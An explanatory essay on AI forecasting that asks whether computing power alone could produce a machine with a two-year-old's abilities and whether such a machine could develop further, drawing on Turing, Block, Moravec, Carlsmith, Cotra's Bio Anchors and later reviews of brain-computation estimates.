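# Could Brute-Force Computation Produce an AI at the Level of a Two-Year-Old, and Could It Grow Up?

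## The two claims and what "two-year-old level" means

AI forecasters sometimes describe a machine's abilities by comparing them to those of a child of a given age. One such claim is that computing power alone, applied to existing methods, could produce a machine with the abilities of a two-year-old sooner than most people expect. The usual reply is that a machine able to develop beyond that level, as a child does, is much further away. Neither claim has a canonical author or text, and "at the level of a two-year-old" can mean at least three things.

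The difference matters because of what people would infer from such a machine. Parents can expect a two-year-old to grow into an adult in about sixteen years. Whether people could expect similar growth from a toddler-level machine depends on which of the child's abilities it has and whether it can learn as the child does.

Much writing about AI doesn't ask whether a machine at a child's level could itself grow up. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online explainer about machines more intelligent than people, includes an illustrative timeline in which some AIs show vaguely human-like abilities "at the level of a young child" by 2047 and still fall short of a smart human in late 2065. The timeline places the child below the adult on a single scale of ability, and the field as a whole moves up that scale. The 2047 machine itself doesn't have to grow up for this to happen, because researchers can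 build a better one.

### Turing's child machine

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence," a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, is best known for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Near the end, Turing considered how to write a program good enough to play it. He estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested simulating a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it.

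Turing traced the adult mind to its initial state ("say at birth"), the education it has received, and other experience that nobody would call education. A programmer would have to write only the initial state. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

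Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster. He had already tried a small version, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Roboticists took up the proposal in earnest decades later.

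Turing's child-machine proposal differs from the modern claim in two ways. First, his machine starts at birth, with none of a two-year-old's abilities, so its whole value lies in what it would become. Second, Turing thought the obstacle was mainly programming and expected engineers to provide adequate hardware, so his view differs from the view that hardware is most of the answer.

### Training, parameters, FLOP and sample efficiency

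Today's developers write even less of the finished mind than Turing proposed. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI systems, is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These usually start at random values, and training adjusts them. The program takes an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, computes a guess, measures how far off it was, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After repeating this with enough examples, the network guesses well, though nobody has written rules for doing so. In most language models, the parameters then stay fixed while people use the model.

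A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six has a simple origin. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to compute its guess, and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with one billion parameters and twenty billion tokens therefore costs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and never idled, would finish in 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

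A training run's computation is a total, measured in FLOP, while hardware speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. A brain also has a rate, if its activity can be translated into arithmetic at all. To compare a child with a training run, we multiply the brain's rate by time. Two years contain about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a brain that performed the equivalent of R FLOP per second would have performed roughly 6.3 × 10⁷ × R FLOP by the child's second birthday. Estimates of R differ by several orders of magnitude.

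The podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* makes roughly this comparison: humans use more computation than other animals by having a larger brain and a longer childhood, much as a developer might train a bigger model for longer. This compares only amounts of computation and leaves open whether each operation is as useful in a network as in a brain.

Sample efficiency is a separate quantity that measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one learner recognises giraffes reliably after ten pictures and another needs ten thousand, the first is a thousand times more sample-efficient at that task. Poor sample efficiency can worry people for two reasons. First, the learner needs more data, and so more computation, to reach the same level, which costs more. Second, a learner that needs a thousand times more examples may lack whatever makes children learn quickly,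 and that may limit it in other ways. Spending more on computation can address the first worry but not the second.

### The two arguments, step by step

In this debate, "brute force" means getting a result by applying more computation to known general methods, without new ideas about how minds work.

- B1. A two-year-old's abilities come out of a finite amount of computation, performed by the child's brain, and one can estimate how much.
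- B2. Developers can buy that much computation, or many times as much, now or soon.
- B3. Known general methods can turn enough extra computation into ability, even where the machine lacks a child's experience and inborn structure (what a learner has before any experience: its architecture, learning rules, drives and any built-in knowledge).
- B4. None of a two-year-old's abilities lies beyond what those methods can learn.
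- B5. Most people expect such a machine to wait for new ideas, and so they expect it late.
- Conclusion B. Computing power alone could yield a machine with a two-year-old's abilities sooner than most people expect.

The reply is an argument about growth.

- G1. A two-year-old goes on acquiring new kinds of ability for many years, and this depends on something the child already has, the capacity to grow.
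- G2. A machine could match a two-year-old's abilities without having that capacity.
- G3. Extra computation on known methods will not supply the capacity. Someone has to find new ideas.
- G4. Those ideas will take much longer to arrive than the computation will.
- Conclusion G. A machine that can develop beyond a two-year-old's level is much further away than a machine at that level.

The first argument depends mostly on B3. B1 and B2 are about quantities, and both could be true even if that much computation would not produce an AI at the level of a two-year-old. B1 also counts only the computation done by the child's own brain. Evolution shaped that brain over hundreds of millions of years before the child was born, and anyone who leaves this out of the count has to explain how the machine will do without it.

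B5 has little evidence behind it. In 2011, Alexander Kruel began emailing questions to AI researchers and others for his *Interview series on risks from AI*. He asked by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*, reports twenty full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. These medians are for adult professional skills, so they give no baseline for when people expect AI to have a two-year-old's abilities. A person could expect a machine mathematician by 2035 and a machine toddler well after that, or the other way round.

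The delicate step in the growth argument is from G2 to G3. Even if a machine could have the abilities without the capacity, it does not follow that computation will not supply the capacity. The latter claim is a prediction about engineering and needs its own evidence. G4 is even harder to support, because nobody can reliably predict when new ideas will arise.

The two conclusions are compatible as stated. If both are true, there will be a long period in which machines reach a toddler's level but don't advance beyond it. If B is true and G is false, the first toddler-level machine would be an early sign that an adult-level one was coming. G could also be true if B is false and a toddler-level machine is a long way off.

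### Three things "two-year-old level" can mean

Some of Kruel's interviewees noticed the ambiguity in an earlier version of his questions, which asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence". William Uther, a computer scientist, asked whether this meant a robot that would be as smart as a 20-year-old human after twenty years of training, and if so, whether Kruel meant the robot before or after that training. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, remarked that "human-level" might mean child-level or adult-level. He had assumed adult-level in one of his forecasts, and told readers who meant child-level to add 20 years.

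Demski also comes close to part of the brute-force argument. He put most of his probability for human-level AI between 2020 and 2030, partly because he expected hardware able to simulate a human brain to be widely available and thought less powerful hardware would be enough. He expected software to follow perhaps five to ten years later. But he did not make the growth argument. He added twenty years for an upbringing and assumed that a child-level machine could have one. G2 concerns whether that assumption is true.

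Kruel later reworded his question to ask about AI as good as humans "or better, perhaps unevenly" at named skills. This makes for a clearer forecast because it drops the comparison with a child. Keeping that comparison requires three separate terms.

*Toddler-level performance* means scoring as well as a two-year-old on a chosen set of tests. Its meaning depends on which tests are chosen. For example, a machine might have toddler-level performance at recognising animals in pictures but not at following a pointing finger.

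*Toddler-level range* means matching a two-year-old across all the child's abilities, including movement, perception, language and dealing with people, not just on selected tests. A machine that can do everything except climb onto a sofa does not meet this standard, even if it converses very well.

A *toddler-level learner* is a system that would develop as a child does if given a child's further experience. Because that development takes years, no single session can establish that a system qualifies. An examiner can get hints by teaching the system a new game and testing it again a week later, but the full test is to raise it and observe how it develops.

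Performance and range differ because range includes every test and performance only some. The learner sense is independent of both. A newborn would fail every toddler test but will become an ordinary two-year-old and then an adult. A blind or paralysed child lacks part of the usual range and still grows up. Turing recognised this about his own machine, which would have no legs and could not go out to fill the coal scuttle. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, to show that education can succeed if teacher and pupil find some way to communicate in both directions.

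So a system can have the capacity to grow without a toddler's abilities. The growth argument needs the converse, abilities without the capacity.

### Three hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme example, an imaginary conversation machine, in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). Its programmers list every typed conversation that could fit into one hour and store those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on. The machine can converse sensibly for the full hour, but Block held that it has the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

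A toddler version of Block's machine would have its table filled with what a two-year-old would say. It would perform at a toddler's level on any spoken test that fits into the hour, but it would have no range and nothing in it would learn. Nobody could build it. Even if the examiner speaks just 50 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 300, there are 300⁵⁰ possible word sequences, or about 10¹²⁴, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but keeping only one in a billion billion still leaves 10¹⁰⁶. Block knew that his machine was impractical, but that didn't matter for his purpose, which was to say what we mean by intelligence.

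It does matter for forecasting, and it helps the brute-force side a little. Any program small enough to build and good enough to handle open conversation must rely on reusable regularities, because it has no room for a table of answers. This argument applies only to open-ended tests. A program could pass a published test of a hundred questions with a table of a hundred rows. Something similar happens by accident when a model's training data includes the test questions, and a toddler-level score then means very little.

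Block's machine also shows a weakness in the definition of a learner. If the programmers extended the table from an hour to sixteen years, with an entry for everything that might happen to the machine, it would talk like a four-year-old after two years and like a teenager after twelve. Judged from outside, it would develop as a child does, although only its place in the table would change. Excluding it requires another condition, such as that experience must alter the system's own workings in ways that help with situations no designer listed. This condition will probably never decide a real case, since the sixteen-year table is even less buildable than the one-hour table, but it is what most people mean when they say that a child grows.

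A more realistic case is a language model trained only on text. It can explain that the largest block in a tower should go at the bottom and that you should let go of each block gently, but it has never stacked any. A two-year-old can't explain this but can build a small tower. The model beats the child on the explaining test and can't take the building test, so it clearly lacks toddler-level range, and whether it has toddler-level performance depends on which tests are chosen.

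How far it falls short is less clear. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, and the model may have only the first kind of knowledge. An experiment could measure the gap by connecting the model to a camera and a robot arm and counting how many attempts it needs to build a tower. If it succeeds after ten tries, the text had already given it most of what it needed. If it needs as much practice as a controller not trained on text, its fluent advice was of little practical use, and B4 looks weaker for every ability that involves a body.

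In the third case, engineers make a perfect copy of a two-year-old's brain, run it in a suitable body, and block every lasting change in the connections between its neurons. Signals still flow, so the copy can briefly remember which cup hides the toy. It scores just as the child would on short tests, which leaves no doubt about its abilities. But it forgets a new word by the next day, and sixteen years later it still has the abilities of a two-year-old.

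Henry Molaison, long known in the literature as H.M., is a partial parallel. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still converse and reason, and could hold a number in mind for as long as he kept rehearsing it, but he formed almost no new memories of facts or events. He still improved with practice at some motor skills, such as tracing a star seen in a mirror. His learning was therefore not completely frozen, which suggests that "the ability to learn" covers several abilities, some of which can survive when others are lost.

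The frozen copy has toddler-level range if range covers only what the child can do in the next minute. But picking up words from week to week is among the most conspicuous things two-year-olds do, and it would be strange to leave it off a list of their abilities. If learning belongs on the list, the frozen copy fails, and the range sense includes part of the learner sense. It includes only part because learning this week's words is a smaller thing than acquiring new kinds of ability for sixteen years. A machine might keep learning words indefinitely without ever acquiring new kinds of ability.

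The frozen copy is a clean example of G2 because it performs like a two-year-old but has no capacity to grow. It doesn't support G3 or G4. If anything, it counts against them, because although performance and the capacity to grow are distinct properties, removing the block is all it would take for the copy to grow up as a full toddler-level learner.

Today's language models resemble the frozen copy in one respect. While its parameters are fixed, a model can use what a person told it earlier in the same conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless someone stores the text and feeds it back in. Developers can resume training at any time. But continual learning, which means adding new skills to a single system over a long period while keeping the old ones intact, is a separate research problem. How far today's models are from being able to grow depends a good deal on how hard that problem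 is.

### Which sense each claim needs

The brute-force argument is easiest to defend when "abilities" means performance, because B4 then covers only the chosen tests. B3 is also easier to defend, since developers who know the target can collect examples of it and measure their progress. A robot is needed only if a test requires one. But the conclusion is also weaker, because a machine that passes a battery of toddler tests might be roughly equal to a two-year-old or closer to Block's table, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

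People have still based large predictions on this kind of milestone. Hector Levesque, a specialist in how machines represent knowledge whom Kruel also interviewed, said that reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old would make him expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. That is a bold inference if the milestone is a ten-year-old's score on a reading test. The inference is much more natural if the machine must read as a ten-year-old does, able to learn from the text and go on to harder books, but nobody could verify that with a reading test.

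In the range sense, the brute-force argument has to cover how a two-year-old deals with furniture, utensils and strangers as well as words, which makes B3 and B4 much stronger claims. In the learner sense, a machine at a two-year-old's level could by definition develop beyond it, so anyone who accepted conclusion B would have to reject conclusion G.

Conclusion G makes little sense as a claim about performance. Developers regularly get higher scores by training a new model from scratch, which improves the line of models without any single model growing up. The growth argument is about one system that continues to develop, so it uses "two-year-old level" in the learner sense.

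Toddler-level performance could be near even if a toddler-level learner is far off, and some people on each side would probably settle for that. The remaining disagreement is about how performance and learning are connected in machines that someone could actually build. Passing a few tests is easy and may involve no learning at all. As the list of tests grows closer to everything a two-year-old does, it includes more tasks that the child solves by learning on the spot. A defender of brute force can therefore argue that training a machine to do all of them would produce a learner. The critic's answer is that a machine could learn words and games at a toddler's pace and still stall, because growing from two to twenty takes something more than the learning a child does from one day to the next.

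## The argument from computing power

With a numerical estimate of the brain's computing rate, readers can use arithmetic to check premises B1 and B2 of the brute-force argument. Stated numerically, the argument has four steps.

1. A computer could do the brain's work at some rate of R FLOP per second.
2. By the second birthday, then, a child's brain has used a finite budget of about 6.3 × 10⁷ × R FLOP.
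3. Developers have already completed training runs of that size.
4. General learning methods turn computation into ability, so a run of that size, or some affordable multiple of it, can produce a two-year-old's abilities.

Although R is uncertain, step 3 is fairly well supported, because the largest training runs already exceed most of R's plausible range. Step 4 restates B3.

### Moravec's retina

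Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how many computer instructions match a given amount of nerve tissue. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, about a million fibres lead out of the retina. Each signals edges or motion in one small patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections per second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

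Scaling up by size is the least reliable step. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. From the falling price of hardware, he projected that a $10,000 computer would reach that rate by about 2020 or 2030.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts on the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed Moravec's method in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The factor for scaling from retina to brain could be from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest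 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from those networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain, while Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith treats the higher numbers as weak evidence because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

### Carlsmith's count of synapses

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts more weight on a count of the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Carlsmith starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.

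In the simplest model, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes one FLOP to simulate. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can add that amount in a single operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for working out when each neuron fires. For about 10¹¹ neurons, that adds another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the overall range stays about the same. Learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, is a larger uncertainty. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits into the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow.

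Many older estimates were higher because they assumed neurons fire much more often, in some cases 100 times a second. The brain's energy supply makes this unlikely. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. Other estimates go much higher. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, got 10²¹ in 2015 by including computations that might happen inside a neuron's branches. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who studied what it would take to copy a brain in software, gave figures from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ depending on how much detail the copy needs. The highest figure is for simulating individual molecules.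 Physics sets a rough upper limit, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle). Sandberg calculated that a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 2 × 10²² bits per second.

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is his guess at a rate that would be enough for a computer with the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you have ever seen is an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He also has little confidence in the underlying neuroscience. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked, and the methods still failed to explain how it processes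 information.

### Two years of computation

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, two years of brain activity take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Carlsmith's range gives 6 × 10²⁰ to 6 × 10²⁴. These figures assume the brain runs at the adult rate from birth. A small child's brain differs from an adult's in size and number of synapses, but correcting for this would probably make little difference compared with a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

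Developers had passed the central figure for the toddler's budget by 2019, when DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or five times the central figure. Only outside estimates are available for more recent models. GPT-4 (2023) is estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 300 times the central figure and three times the top of the range. The largest published estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), or some 8,000 times the central figure.

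Step 3 is therefore true unless Carlsmith's whole range is too low. If Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second were right, two years at that rate would total 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4.

But AlphaStar also shows that step 3 establishes little. Its developers used more computation than the central estimate for a child's first two years, and the result was an excellent StarCraft player that can do none of the things a two-year-old does, because they had trained it on StarCraft. The amount of computation limits how much a system can learn, but the training task and the data largely determine what it learns.

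### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Today's neural networks also seem to get less out of each operation than a child does. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in a 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors. She forecast when developers could train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution, by comparing the computation developers could afford with several biological quantities, or anchors.

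Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, sets out the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's central rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra then multiplied this by an uncertain factor, centred on 1,000, because she expected machines to be less efficient than brains. One of her reasons was that many models already train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Another was that human artefacts tend to compare badly with their natural counterparts, taking perhaps 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture.

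The same factor can go into the toddler's sum.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Two years (FLOP) | Two years × 1,000 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10²³ |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

With the factor included, GPT-3's training compute is below even the lowest figure. GPT-4's is a third of the central figure, and Grok 4's is about eight times the central figure but less than a tenth of the highest. If the central rate is right, the factor therefore moves the date when training runs pass the toddler's total from before 2020 to somewhere between 2023 and 2025. Cotra put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $10 million in 2019. At that price, the factor raises the cost of the toddler's computation from roughly $600,000, which a university project could afford, to $600 million, which only a very large company could.

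Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast. The anchor implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained transformative AI with no more computation than AlphaStar used, and a large chance that they could have done it for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford that, but none had done it. This also counts against the toddler version of the argument, though less, because companies would gain much less from an artificial two-year-old and few have tried to make one.

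### From computation to ability

The classic argument for step 4 is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton found a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human insight into the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. Speech recognition and computer vision moved from hand-designed rules and features to statistical learning and then to deep learning. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, Sutton expected methods based on search and learning to keep outperforming the alternatives.

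Sutton's history is good evidence that betting against computation tends to fail in the long run. It's weaker evidence for step 4, the claim that the methods already known are enough for a particular goal. Researchers had to invent the general methods that won, and Sutton advised looking for more of them. His examples also had convenient measures of success. A chess program either wins or loses, and it can play itself millions of times. There is no comparable score for matching a two-year-old's abilities, and no easy way for a program to practise them.

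Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued for a similar conclusion from the history of flight in "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" (2021). Powered flight came soon after engines delivered enough power for their weight, and engineers didn't need to reproduce most of what makes a bird complicated. A sceptic before 1903 would therefore have been wrong to think powered flight was a long way off because birds are complicated, efficient and poorly understood. Kokotajlo thinks computation may play the same role in AI that engine power played in flight. If so, the complexity and mystery of the brain are poor reasons to expect a long wait after developers can match its computation.

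This is a good argument against one kind of pessimism, but the events of 1903 complicate it. Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers' and fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. The Wrights had worked out how to control an aircraft in flight and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Good engines made flight possible soon, partly because they gave many people a reason to work on the other problems. Cheap computation might similarly lead to a toddler-level machine soon, but through methods other than brute force.

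The analogy also depends on what "two-year-old level" means. An aeroplane outperforms birds at carrying weight quickly over long distances, but it can't perch on a twig, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. Early aviators picked one ability and matched it, as developers do when they aim for toddler-level performance on a particular task. Matching a toddler's full range of abilities is more like building a machine that can do everything a bird can, which a century of better engines hasn't achieved.

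### Having the computation but not the algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that forecasts of AI based on biology are fundamentally mistaken. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody infers that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That inference looks silly because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Brains and chips also use computation very differently, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing their operations seems more reasonable only because people know less about that difference. In his view, the amount of computation an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing, so it cannot be worked out from measurements of a brain.

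Moravec held that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. His hardware projection came true on time. In 2020, a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, ten times the rate he had specified, but nobody had a program that would make the chip think like a person.

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith notes that by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still don't know enough about what the neurons do, and a shortage of computing power can hardly be the main obstacle.

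A defender of the toddler calculation can answer that developers didn't know how to write GPT-4 either. Carlsmith observes that training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. Designers need only a learning algorithm, which they have. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seriously undermines a forecast that compares chip speed with brain speed, as Moravec's did, but is weaker against one that compares a training run with a childhood. The remaining objection is that deep learning may be the wrong algorithm for some of what a toddler learns.

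The objection also doesn't imply that AI is far away. Yudkowsky is confident that someone with a good enough understanding could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain. He objects that we can't calculate from the biological numbers when this will happen, so a date based on them could be too early or too late.

### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime anchor

Byrnes defends the lifetime anchor while accepting that the algorithm is missing. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence has a "secret sauce", a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, which people don't yet understand but eventually will. He says he doesn't exactly believe all this. But if it's true, companies' failure to train transformative AI with AlphaStar's budget is no evidence against the anchor, because nobody can run an algorithm before discovering it.

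Byrnes also thinks that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons into computer operations. Byrnes estimates that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second might draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times what a brain uses. That figure already includes the inefficiency of human engineering. Multiplying it by another 1,000 because artefacts are generally inefficient would give an implausible 200 megawatts.

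He would put the factor well below 1. Carlsmith's figure roughly covers simulating the brain's signals, and once people understand an algorithm, they can usually run it with far less computation than it takes to simulate the original hardware. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, one line of code containing a sine function might replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

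The double-counting point is persuasive against Cotra's comparison with artefacts, but it does not apply to her other reason, that current models need far more data than people do. Byrnes avoids that problem by assuming an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain. On his assumptions, he finds it plausible (a probability above 25%) that a full training run would cost less than $10 million and that industrial-scale systems would follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery.

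Byrnes's argument supports the brute-force claim only in part. He makes the available computing power seem ample, but only once someone has a new idea about how minds work, and brute force is supposed to succeed without one. If he is right, the money and chips for a toddler-level machine have been available for years, and when it arrives depends almost entirely on research.

A machine could go through two years of experience in much less time. AlphaStar's training lasted 14 days, so a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP at the same speed would take about nine days. A learner that needed a physical robot to explore real rooms and talk to real people couldn't learn so fast. Byrnes doubts that this will be a serious obstacle, because he expects AIs to learn mostly from videos, books and virtual environments. It's a bigger worry for a machine that has to match a two-year-old, whose abilities largely involve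 moving around, handling things and dealing with people.

### Evolution's share of the work

The two-year total leaves out evolution's contribution. Cotra's report has a separate anchor for that, an estimate of the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past. The estimate is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, upwards of 10¹⁷ times the toddler's total. If developers had to perform that much computation, step 3 would be false by an enormous margin.

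Engineers almost certainly don't have to reproduce all of evolution's computation. Most of the estimated total comes from nematodes, because there are so many of them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a sign that the calculation no longer measures what it was meant to, because what individual worms computed has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. Engineers can also choose a promising design, whereas evolution had to wait for a mutation.

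Moravec gives another reason to think genetic inheritance is limited. The human genome holds only a few billion bits. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, and if he is right to suppose that each stores a byte, they hold about 100,000 times as much information as the genome. So the genome can't specify every connection in the brain, and much of the detail must come from growth and experience.

However, a short recipe can be hard to find. A twelve-digit code fits on a scrap of paper, but guessing it could take a trillion attempts. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but it doesn't show how much computation would be needed to discover that information. The computation needed to match a toddler therefore lies somewhere between the two-year sum and the evolutionary total, depending on how much inborn structure a machine needs and whether enough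 data and computation can replace it.

### Operations that are not alike

Another objection is that a brain doesn't perform floating-point operations (FLOP). Its signals are noisy, its parts work in parallel without a common clock, and it stores memories in the same tissue that does the computing. FLOP may therefore seem like the wrong unit for measuring its computing power.

Carlsmith agrees that there may be no single number of FLOP "equivalent" to a brain. He asks how many would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks by any method, a question that has an answer even if nothing in the brain resembles arithmetic. Moravec's figure is also an estimate of the computation needed to do the same tasks. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He thought this was too few to simulate a neuron, but he was assuming efficient programs that reproduce the work of a thousand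 neurons together.

The reply is sound about operations, but a computer also has to store information and move it to where the arithmetic happens. In brain modelling, this is often the bottleneck. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Counting only FLOP may therefore overstate how adequate the hardware is.

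The difference between brains and chips also matters more for training an AI than for running it. Cotra's factor of 1,000 was meant to account for this difference, but nobody has measured that factor for a two-year-old's abilities as a whole.

### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra's overall forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to about 2040. In his February 2026 review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that growth in computation would drive AI progress and with a good estimate of how much companies would spend. But he thinks her date was about twenty years too late.

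He argues that the main problem was the estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. Cotra assumed about 30% a year. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which uses data from the research institute Epoch AI and puts the rate closer to 200%, or a threefold gain each year. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't work on that goal directly. Later research suggested instead that gains come faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an old and easy one like matching AlexNet.

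Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, this produced an effective gain of 10.7 times a year, compared with the roughly 3.6 times Cotra had expected. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model, its projected date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The correction also affects the estimate for a toddler. Threefold efficiency gains each year for six years multiply to 729. If the thousandfold inefficiency was right in 2020, and if the gains carried over to a toddler's abilities, nearly all of that inefficiency had gone by 2026. The second assumption is very uncertain, because Epoch's figures come mostly from language models, and progress in predicting text may do little for learning to climb stairs.

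Better methods account for nearly half of the 10.7-fold annual gain, measured in orders of magnitude. These are mostly improvements in engineering, not new ideas about how minds work, but they took a good deal of human ingenuity. AI's progress since 2020 therefore hasn't come from brute force alone.

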